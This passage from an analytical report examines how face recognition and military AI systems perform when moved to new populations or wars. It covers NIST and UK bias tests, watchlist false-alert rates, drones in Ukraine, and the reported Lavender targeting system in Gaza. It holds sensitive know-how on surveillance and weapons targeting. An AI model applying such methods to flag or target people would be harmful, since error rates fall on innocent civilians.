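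The large experiment didn't control for every difference between the two sets of people, and the controlled experiment was small. The country where an algorithm was developed is also only a rough guide to its training data. But NIST's much larger study supports the result.

For that study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police, border crossings, and applications for visas and immigration benefits. The rate of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common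 among women than men, and among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, with low false match rates. This suggests that much of the difference comes from how developers train their software, because if these faces were simply harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had high false match rates too. NIST had no access to the training data that could prove this.

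### NIST's results from 2025 and 2026

Developers have long since replaced the software in both studies, and NIST continues to test the new versions. Its March 2025 table covers pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 pairs overall, then reports the false match rate separately across five regions, five age groups and both sexes.

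Even the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to a Federation of American Scientists analysis cited in CaraComp's article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software. The ratio compares the extremes among 50 groups, so most differences are smaller. It also doesn't give the error rates themselves, which could be tiny for both groups.

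A separate NIST table covers searches, in which the software compares one photograph with a collection. NIST's guide to this table, updated in December 2025, gives three examples. In one, false alerts are about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, they are about 19 times as common for West African women as for Eastern European women. In the third, no group has more than three times the rate of Eastern European women, so large differences are not inevitable.

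The first two examples differ less after correcting for the makeup of the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. False matches are mostly between people of the same sex and region, so a woman from a group with more women in the gallery has more chances of a false match. If false alerts rise in proportion to the number of women from the same region, the gap per comparison with Eastern European women is about 60-fold for East Asian women (200 ÷ 3.4) and about 50-fold for West African women (19 ÷ 0.38). NIST warns that these rates don't carry over to other galleries and recommends the table for comparing algorithms on this one.

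In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported that differences between demographic groups persisted in the September 2026 results even as the leading algorithms changed.

### Searching a watchlist

At a checkpoint, the software compares every passerby with a list of wanted people. If the comparisons are independent and each has a false match rate of *f*, the chance that someone who isn't on a list of *N* faces triggers at least one false alert is

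1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

With 10,000 faces on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, about 1% of searches give a false alert. At 50 times that rate, about 39% do. The table shows how these percentages change with the length of the list.

| Faces on the list | False alerts at 1 in a million | False alerts at 50 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99% |

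Suppose 5,000 people who aren't on the list of 10,000 pass the checkpoint in a day. At the lower rate, soldiers would deal with about 50 false alerts, which they might manage to check. At the higher rate, there would be nearly 2,000. If five wanted people also passed and the software recognized them all, 1 alert in 11 would be correct at the lower rate and about 1 in 400 at the higher. A label shift could reduce the share of correct alerts further if wanted people are rarer in the new theater than in the old.

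The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification, because some people resemble many others and their false matches come in clusters. For a given average rate, clustering means fewer people trigger a false alert, but those who do may trigger one at every checkpoint they pass. The formula also assumes that the false match rate applies to every face on the list. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 faces belong to the passerby's group, and faces from other groups rarely match, the 39% falls to about 5%.

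NIST cautions that the formula applies only to software that carries out a search as a series of separate comparisons, which some search algorithms don't do. For those algorithms, it says, testers have to measure differences between groups in actual searches. A buyer can use the formula to spot a possible problem, but not as a substitute for such a test.

### A system in long police use

Britain's Police National Database shows how long such differences can go unnoticed. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police have been able to search it by face since 2013 and now do so about 25,000 times a month. They compare images from sources such as security cameras and phones with about 19 million custody photographs. Cognitec supplies the software. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* dates the installation of version 5.5 to November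 2021.

In December 2025, the UK government published the results of a facial recognition test it had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said it had learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

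For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers used photographs of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The volunteers were mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. In 3,513 searches the database contained the volunteer's own photograph, and the software ranked it first in all but three. A police force judging the software by how often it found the right person would have seen practically no difference between groups.

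The differences appeared in another 3,914 searches. For these, the testers had removed the volunteer's photograph, so any result above the threshold was wrong. The table shows the percentage of these searches that returned at least one wrong person.

| Group | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
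| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The difference between white people and the other two groups is statistically clear, but its exact size is uncertain because the standard error of the figure for white people is as large as the figure itself. The rate was also lower for people over 41 (0.1%) than for those aged 21 to 29 (5.2%), perhaps partly because only about a quarter of the photographs in the database showed people over 40.

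The Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them in more than 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the groups differ. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test one, which gives more chances of a false match at any given threshold. A person whose old custody photograph is wrongly matched may become a suspect in a crime someone else committed.

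The laboratory also calculated how the overall rate changes with the mix of people police search for. At a threshold of 0.70 and with equal numbers from each group, 34% of searches for people outside the database returned a false match. Reweighting the groups by their share of arrests, which made the mix more than 80% white, lowered the figure to 13%. For Black people alone, it was 51%. An operator who measured 13% at home could therefore see a rate about four times as high abroad with the same software.

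The government replied that a trained operator and then an investigator review each possible match, and that they must find other evidence before they act. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant variation between groups, and planned to try it in operations in early 2026. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

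The inspectorate, which reported in November 2026, counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. These figures show how much police use the software but not how accurate it is, because they don't include how many of the matches were the right person. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

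UK police inspectors also found weaknesses in the human review of results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, says that some investigators didn't know the results were leads rather than evidence. In a few cases, officers relied on them too heavily and took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

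Long use by police or soldiers is unlikely to reveal differences in face recognition error rates between groups, because users rarely learn whether each search result was correct or count the errors by group.

### Small errors and the industry's reply

The industry accepts that differences exist but argues that they matter little in good products. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that a large ratio can separate two very small numbers. In the 2019 study, for example, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, but all these rates were far below 1%. The association adds that differences in false alerts were "undetectable" in search algorithms from six suppliers. Grother and colleagues do report such algorithms and call them an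 important exception.

The argument is strong for one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveler against a passport. It is weaker for searches, because small false match rates add up over many comparisons. The association says that short lists limit false matches and mentions the 250 passengers on a flight. For a list that long, the watchlist formula gives false alerts in 2.5% of searches at a false match rate of 0.01%, and in 22% at a rate of 0.1%. An operator would normally choose a stricter threshold for searches, which lowers both figures but not necessarily the ratio between them.

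The British test gives a similar result. At a threshold of 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match. The database contained about 30,000 photographs of Black women. If nearly all the false matches came from those photographs, the false match rate per comparison was only about 3.5 in a million, which is excellent by the standard of a passport check.

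The association also questions some of the data, noting that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people from Somalia but 0.07% for people from neighboring Ethiopia, whose main ethnic group is closely related. Mislabeled photographs could explain the difference, since a correct match would count as a false one if officials had recorded the same person under two names. That is a good reason to distrust the Somali figure. But wrong labels would affect every algorithm run on the same photographs, so they can't easily explain why Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces while most others had high ones.

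The industry's best support comes from live use, in which cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The rate of false alerts was 0.0003%. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1.38 million faces and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny, although a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate. These rates are very low for ethnically mixed cities, but ten false alerts in London are too few to measure differences between groups unless the differences are very large.

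London's police had also prepared for this use by commissioning the National Physical Laboratory to test their algorithm under operating conditions, even though they already knew from NIST that it was a good one, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). By contrast, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, according to a US Federal Trade Commission finding cited in NIST's guide. The commission barred the company from using face recognition for five years.

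A claim about the best algorithms is also weak evidence of how well the one a buyer gets will perform. The association expected that weaker products would seldom reach the market. But Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that British police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had updated several times since. The newer versions may well be better.

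An "undetectable" difference may still be real if the test was small. At a threshold of 0.85, the British test found a false-alert rate of 1.2% for Black women and no false alerts for white people, and the laboratory considered the overall variation not statistically significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so a real difference of that size could look like chance. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* used the same photographs to test a Corsight product and also reports no significant differences at two thresholds. Such results rule out large differences but not small ones, which matter when a watchlist is long enough.

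### Setting a new threshold

A buyer who finds too many false matches in a new population can raise the threshold. The British results show how this affects both false matches and correct ones. The next table gives the hit rate, the percentage of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database.

| Group | Threshold 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
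| Asian men | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Black women | 99.4 | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| Black men | 98.9 | 95.3 | 83.0 |
| White women | 98.6 | 96.8 | 92.1 |
| White men | 98.8 | 97.0 | 90.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the false-alert rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while their missed-match rate rises from 0.6% to 2%. In a theater where everyone had scores like theirs, this change would prevent most false alerts and add few missed matches. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false alerts for every group in the test, but the software then misses 17% of the Black men in the database and 1% of the Asian men. A single strict threshold for a mixed population can therefore remove the disparity in false alerts but cause one in missed matches.

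Raising the threshold loses more correct matches when photographs are poor. The volunteers in the British test sat for sharp pictures, unlike most people recorded by surveillance cameras. O'Toole and colleagues tested harder images, raising the threshold to keep the false match rate at 1 in 1,000 among pairs of strangers of the same sex and race. The hit rate fell from 79% to 69% on moderately difficult images and from 15% to 8% on difficult ones. Their software is old, but the reason for the drop still applies. When a photograph is poor, its score against another picture of the same person is often only just above the threshold, so a small increase in the threshold loses many correct matches.

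A new threshold also can't make the software better at telling people apart. If photographs of two different people in the target population often score as high as two photographs of the same person, every threshold produces either many false matches or many missed ones. The buyer then needs a different algorithm, or one retrained on suitable faces. A threshold doesn't help either when police or soldiers ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. As Grother and colleagues point out, every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns the wrong people. The outcome depends on the person who reviews the results.

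Measuring the local false match rate is easier than collecting labeled images of enemy vehicles, because a tester needs only photographs known to show different people. Photographs of 5,000 residents yield about 12.5 million pairs, enough to expect a dozen false matches at a rate of one in a million. The pairs overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 12.5 million independent pairs, but they would easily reveal a fifty-fold increase in the false match rate. Measuring the hit rate takes more work, because the tester needs a second photograph of each person, taken with the cameras and in the lighting conditions expected in use. An update can change the scale of the scores, so the buyer has to repeat both measurements with each new version.

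## Reports from systems moved between wars

The face recognition tests changed the population and kept the software the same. When an army takes a drone or a targeting program to a new war, the place, the opponent, the users and often the software version change at once. Most accounts of the results come from soldiers, companies and reporters, who seldom count errors. These accounts are still valuable because they describe military systems in real use.

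A drone that misses its target hasn't necessarily failed to recognize it. It has to take off, reach the area, recognize the target and then strike it with a working warhead. The chance of a hit is the product of the chances of getting through each stage after the one before:

*P(hit)* = *P(launch)* × *P(arrive)* × *P(recognize)* × *P(strike)*.

Suppose one drone completes these stages 80%, 60%, 90% and 83% of the time, and another completes them 95%, 95%, 50% and 80% of the time. Both hit their targets in about 36% of attempts. The first has a good detector but often loses its way or its radio link, so it should improve in a theater with less jamming. The second would hardly benefit, because its detector misses half the targets.

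### American drones in Ukraine

Skydio, a Californian company known for small reconnaissance drones that use cameras and neural networks to avoid obstacles, supplied hundreds of them to Ukraine. According to Babel, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that the drones had flown off course and got lost under Russian jamming. Ukrainian officials also said that American drones sometimes couldn't take off, carry a useful load or fly as far as advertised. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, did not dispute the poor results. According to the Kyiv Independent, he said every class of American drone had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than other systems.

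These faults were in navigation, radio links and airframes. They do not show how well Skydio's obstacle avoidance worked, because a drone that has lost its way is a poor test of that software. Skydio designed its next military model, the X10D, to change radio bands under jamming and to fly without satellite navigation.

American troops used AeroVironment's Switchblade against small groups of fighters in Afghanistan. It is a loitering munition, which stays in the air over an area until an operator chooses a target. AeroVironment's chief executive, Nawabi (2024), objected in *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* to the company's inclusion in the Journal's article. He wrote that thousands of its systems, including Switchblades, were operating successfully in Ukraine under heavy jamming, and pointed to new orders from the US Army and Marine Corps. He gave no hit rates, and new orders are evidence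 of customers' confidence more than of performance. Neither his account nor the Journal's is detailed enough to separate the effects of the weapon's software from those of its radio link, its small warhead or its crews' training.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that Anduril, a Californian company, sent about 40 of its uncrewed Ghost reconnaissance helicopters to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter said the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that an updated model, the Ghost X, fixed the problems when it reached the front in December 2023.

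The Ghost X then moved from Ukraine to American units, where other faults appeared. One drone spun out of control and crashed during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem that it has since fixed. A spokesman for the US Army's 10th Mountain Division said the drone had performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude, but needed better power management in extreme cold. So fixing the navigation for Ukraine didn't guarantee that the rotor and batteries would work elsewhere. None of these reports describes a mistake by a learned model.

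Anduril's Altius, a winged drone that can carry explosives, has a more contradictory record. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using it in 2024 because it lost communications and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But a UK-led international fund paid for another shipment in 2025, and Britain's defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones. Both reports may be true, because the navy received its drones later and for use in the Black Sea, where the terrain, the targets and probably the jamming differ from those at the front. If so, the Altius did badly in one part of the war and well in another. The SSU's missed targets also don't show that the software failed, since a drone may miss simply because it has lost its link.

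In November 2025, two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after diving 8,000 feet. Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. In Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company describes the failures as part of a development process. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, had said in March that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Ukrainian armed forces declined to comment on the equipment because the effectiveness of weapons is a state secret.

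Shield AI's V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that can fly for 12 hours, operated successfully in heavily jammed airspace where the other American drones had failed, according to DroneXL (2024), which also relies on the Wall Street Journal. Its software can fly it without satellite navigation or a remote pilot. The learned software probably contributed to the success, although DroneXL doesn't compare flights with and without it. The result is good evidence that a foreign drone can operate despite jamming, but weaker evidence of how well onboard software would recognize targets.

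### Helsing's drones

Helsing, a German company, has supplied Ukraine with two types of attack drone, with the German government paying. It first received an order for 4,000 HF-1s, which it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. In early 2025 the company announced 6,000 of the faster HX-2, which can reach targets up to 100 kilometers away. The HX-2's software proposes a target, and once the pilot confirms it, the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

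The first reports on the HX-2 were poor. Bloomberg obtained an internal German military presentation, dated November 20, 2025, about trials in Ukraine. The faults fall into three groups:

- **Launch.** In front-line tests by a Ukrainian unit, only 25% of the drones got into the air, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult.
- **Radio link.** Jamming near the front cut communications between the drones and their operators, as UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* recounts.
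- **Software.** Some drones lacked the AI components for finding targets by sight, navigating in mid-flight and steering the final approach, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*.

The trials of drones without the AI components tested only the rest of the system, so they provide no evidence of how well those components work.

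The German newspaper Die Welt separately reported a hit rate of 35.7%. According to Militarnyi's summary of the investigation, the causes of failure were mostly unrelated to Russian air defenses. They included unstable video, rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky maneuvers, and limited ability to acquire targets. The trouble acquiring targets might be a weakness of the learned model, but it could also result from bad video or missing components. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of flights. Five hits in 14 flights would give 35.7%, but the drone's true rate could then plausibly be from 13% to 65%. With 357 hits in 1,000 flights, the range would be about 33% to 39%.

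Helsing denied that the HX-2 often failed at takeoff. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, a spokesperson calls Bloomberg's main source, a presentation, "unapproved and unverified" and says that Ukraine's army had ordered more than 1,000 of the drones. According to the Kyiv Post, Germany's defense ministry said that its management hadn't reviewed or approved the presentation. That makes the presentation less authoritative, but it doesn't contradict any of its findings.

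DW reporters later watched a drone mission near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, for *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The motor failed to start at the first attempt, and the crew had trouble connecting the drone to its ground station. The drone eventually took off, but clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew abandoned the flight. On the next mission, in better weather, the same crew hit a truck and showed the reporters video of it. The unit's commander also said the recognition software couldn't tell whether a target had already been destroyed. That weakness would matter more on an old battlefield full of wrecks than in the first days of a new war.

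A sergeant in the unit said the HF-1 had also done badly at first, but Helsing had improved it after complaints and it now hit more than half its targets in the area. If he is right, early failure rates can become outdated as quickly as early success rates. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 hadn't yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting the drone to changes in Russian jamming.

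By October the reports were more favorable. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Helsing's earlier answer to DW unless most of the flights were recent. The source also said that units valued the HX-2 because it could hit targets near Donetsk that drones dependent on the Starlink satellite network couldn't reach. This advantage would shrink in a theater where Starlink works, even if the HX-2 performed just as well, because rival drones could reach the same targets.

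Helsing also reported a "100% strike rate" from three weeks of trials in Portugal, with satellite navigation jammed and some targets moving. The number of strikes matters here too, because a drone that hits 10 times out of 10 could still have a true hit rate as low as 74%, whereas 50 out of 50 would make a rate below 94% unlikely. In November the HX-2 and a rival from the German company Stark passed live-fire trials in Germany, before planned deliveries to a brigade in Lithuania. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the trials covered the final approach and the warhead, and that the procurement office didn't disclose the number of shots or the success rates. Those stages caused few of the problems reported from Ukraine, where drones more often failed at launch or on the way to the target.

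### Merops in Poland, Romania and the Middle East

Merops, an American system, moved in the other direction, out of Ukraine. It launches small drones, called Surveyors, to destroy attack drones in flight. It can identify and close in on a drone, and it uses AI to navigate when the opponent jams satellite signals and communications. Rozouvan's *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months* cites a NATO official who said Ukraine had used it for more than 18 months by November 2025.

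Forces News' *Bang for your buck* credits the system with destroying more than 1,000 Russian drones, worth $200 million, with $15 million of interceptors. At the quoted price of $14,500 each, $15 million buys about 1,030 interceptors, so either nearly every one hit or the sum leaves out the ones that missed. The $200 million figure is also doubtful, because it implies about $200,000 per drone, while US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll later put the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000. At that price, 1,000 drones would be worth two to three times as much as the interceptors, instead of 13 times. Russia's upgraded version may cost more than Iran's original, so the true ratio could lie in between.

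**Poland and Romania.** American, Polish and Romanian soldiers began training with Merops in November 2025, two months after at least 20 drones crossed into Poland. The drones that stray over the border are the same types that Merops was used against in Ukraine, so they should look the same to its software. But drones are much rarer in Poland and Romania than in Ukraine, relative to birds and civilian aircraft, and this label shift could lower the share of alerts that are correct.

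Poland trained its Merops operators and scheduled certification firings for May and June, according to Defence Blog's *Poland begins fielding MEROPS drone interceptor system*. Romania declared the system fully operational after what its Ministry of National Defence calls rigorous testing and evaluation in *The Merops counter-UAS system has been integrated into the defense posture*. Cozmei's (2026) *România a doborât cinci drone rusești, Polonia, niciuna* reports that by October 2026 Romania had shot down five Russian drones and Poland none.

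Those totals don't measure how well Merops performed. Euronews' *Romania says F-16 shot down drone over the country's airspace* (2026) reports that an F-16 fighter shot down at least one of the five drones counted for Romania. Poland's zero could mean that no drone came within range of a launcher, that commanders held their fire over populated areas, or that interceptors missed, and only misses would count against the system.

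**The Middle East.** After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran launched many Shahed drones at targets around the Persian Gulf. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies spent billions of dollars on missiles within days and turned to Ukraine's experience with cheap interceptors. Ukrainian firms couldn't export their interceptors at the time, but the American makers of the Merops interceptor could.

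This move was favorable in one respect. Iran was firing a much more basic version of the drone that Russia keeps refining, an American official told Burrows (2026) in *The U.S. is sending an AI-powered anti-drone system to the Mideast*. The official called the American response up to then "disappointing". Radars set to spot fast missiles have trouble with drones and can mistake them for birds or planes, so part of the difficulty was finding the targets.

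A defense official told Janes that more than 20 Merops systems went to the region and were working within two weeks of Iran's first counterstrikes. They had additional radars, which may have compensated for a weakness in the Ukrainian configuration or only extended the area each system could monitor. In either case, the system that defended American bases differed slightly from the one with the record in Ukraine.

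Driscoll told Congress that the Army had bought 13,000 interceptors in about eight days and that they were bringing down Shaheds. Altman (2026), in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, treats this as a success but notes that Driscoll didn't say how often soldiers had used them or how many drones they had destroyed. TWZ reports that the Army downed more than 1,400 Iranian missiles and drones in two campaigns, but that total covers its other weapons too. Merops probably worked in its second war, but it is unknown whether it worked as well as it had in Ukraine. The US Army has since named it a candidate for a permanent purchasing program, according to Hepburn (2026), in *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank*.

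The threat in Ukraine has changed. Russia launched more than 2,500 jet-powered drones in August 2026, and Ukraine was testing four new interceptors against them, according to *Ukraine is testing four new drone interceptors as Russia floods its skies* (Murdoch, 2026). The Surveyor interceptor reportedly flies at a little over 280 kilometers per hour. It can overtake a propeller-driven Shahed, which flies at about 185, but one of the jet models can exceed 300. The Surveyor could hit a drone flying that fast only from ahead or the side, however well its software recognized the target. A buyer who expects jet-powered drones should therefore give little weight to the kills in Ukraine, most of which were probably of slower drones.

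### Face recognition in Ukraine and Gaza

Some systems rely on data about a particular population, so how well they work can depend on where they are used. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial search engine from photographs it had copied from the public internet. Its main users before the war were American police. In March 2022 Reuters reported that Ukraine's defense ministry had begun using it for free. The company's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that more than 2 billion of its 10 billion photographs came from VKontakte, a Russian social network. Ukraine could therefore search for Russian soldiers, living or dead, among pictures that they and their friends had posted.

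Time magazine reported in November 2023 that Ukrainian officials had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. The figure shows heavy use, but it comes without a count of wrong identifications. In a search of 10 billion photographs, a false match rate of one in a billion would produce ten false matches on average, though many might show the same few lookalikes. Correct identification depends heavily on the person who compares the results. Ton-That said that Clearview should never be the only source of an identification.

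The result in Ukraine also depended on Clearview's collection of photographs. In a country where few people post pictures of themselves, or where Clearview hasn't copied photographs from the local social networks, the same algorithm would find fewer of the right people. It would still return lookalikes from elsewhere unless the match threshold was strict enough to exclude them.

In Gaza, Israeli military intelligence used face recognition software from Corsight, an Israeli company, together with Google Photos. Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that soldiers photographed Palestinians at checkpoints on the roads people used to flee south, and that the program sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Soldiers at a checkpoint picked out the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, held him for two days, and then returned him to Gaza without an explanation.

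One officer told the newspaper that Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces. The British test that found no significant differences between groups in a Corsight algorithm's performance used clear photographs of volunteers, so it couldn't have revealed this problem. But poor images cause missed matches more often than false ones, so the wrongful flags may have come from a loose threshold, a long watchlist or mistakes in the list itself. The published accounts don't show which. Corsight declined to comment. The Israeli military said that it made significant efforts to minimize harm to uninvolved people, and wouldn't discuss its intelligence capabilities.

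### The accuracy check on Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure from Gaza is 90%, for Lavender, a system that reportedly scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff arrived at the 90% figure about two weeks into the war by checking a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand, and the army then approved its wide use. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

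The Israeli military denies this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process." It described Lavender to the Guardian as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

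If the check took place as described, it measured precision, the share of people flagged who were in fact militants. A sample of 300 would put the figure within about 3 percentage points of 90%, but a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would still mean 3,700 people wrongly flagged. The check would not have detected militants whom the system had missed. Its accuracy also depended on the checkers' own information. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. The officers also said that the army moved the cutoff score up and down, so the 90% applied only to the cutoff in use when the staff took the sample.

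The figure would be a poor forecast for another population even if the software's error rates stayed the same, because precision also depends on how common militants are. The table uses invented numbers for a system with 90% precision in the first population.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Militants among them | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Militants flagged | 22,500 | 2,250 |
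| Other people flagged | 2,500 | 2,640 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 46% |

The system finds 75% of militants and wrongly flags about one in 190 other people in both populations, but more than half of the people it flags in the second population are not militants.

The error rates would probably change as well. According to the reporting, such a system might use signs such as frequent changes of phone or address and membership in a chat group with a known militant. A person who changes address often in peacetime may have something to hide, but in a war most people who move are fleeing. This concept shift could occur within Gaza as the war displaced more people, so a check from the second week might already be unreliable a few months later. Abraham's sources also said that police and civil defense workers were mistakenly flagged, as were people who had a militant's name or his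 old phone. How often such mistakes occur depends on local naming customs, how people share phones, and which public employees work for the armed group's government.

### The dispute over the Indo-Pacific

The largest proposed move would take Ukraine's methods to a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In August 2023 the US deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes it as an attempt to apply the lesson that cheap drones can help a determined defender resist a larger attacker. In 2025 President Trump ordered faster drone production, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for American "drone dominance". Taiwan is also buying drones. Its army told Reuters that it had received 131 from Anduril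 in 2025, including the Altius, but wouldn't comment on how they performed.

Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks much of this is a mistake. In *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), he accepts that small drones have transformed infantry combat and that the US Army is behind, but argues that the war in Ukraine is unusual. Two land armies face each other along a thinly held front of more than 600 miles, and neither controls the air. Both lost so many of their best units early on that they can no longer carry out large armored offensives. Cheap short-range drones do well under those conditions. Bronk expects aircraft, warships and long-range missiles to decide a war with China, and points out that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, has given priority to crewed aircraft and ships. By spending money on drones, the United States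 could lose what remains of its lead in those weapons.

He also complains that companies market products as "transformational" by citing vaguely described use in Ukraine, even though many Western drones failed there. Ghost and Skydio are examples of such failures, but they support his larger argument less strongly, because a drone that failed against Russian jamming in 2022 may since have improved, and a successful drone could still be the wrong weapon for the Pacific.

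*Swarms over the Strait* draws on the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine and on a tabletop exercise, which can suggest how forces might use drones but can't measure how well the drones would work. It finds that the distances in the Pacific put the United States at a disadvantage, because drones with enough range and endurance will cost more than those in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers across at its narrowest, too wide for even the HX-2 to cross. The report therefore recommends buying affordable longer-range drones and storing short-range ones on Taiwan before a war, where defenders could use them against troops who had landed.

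Bronk and CNAS agree that American forces can't simply buy Ukraine's drones and use them across the Pacific. They differ mainly on whether longer-range drones would be worth their cost. That depends on how many would survive Chinese air defenses and jamming. Ukraine's results can't show this, because the longer-range drones would fly different missions against a different opponent.

In *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, Mick Ryan (2025), a retired Australian general, draws ten lessons from the war in Ukraine, including the spread of uncrewed systems and the speed with which both sides adapt. He then uses four "filters" to judge how the lessons apply to the Pacific: geography and distance; terrain, vegetation and weather; the political and cultural environment; and the capability of potential adversaries. Unlike Bronk, Ryan worries that his own country has learned too little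 from Ukraine, especially about drones, defenses against them and long-range strike.

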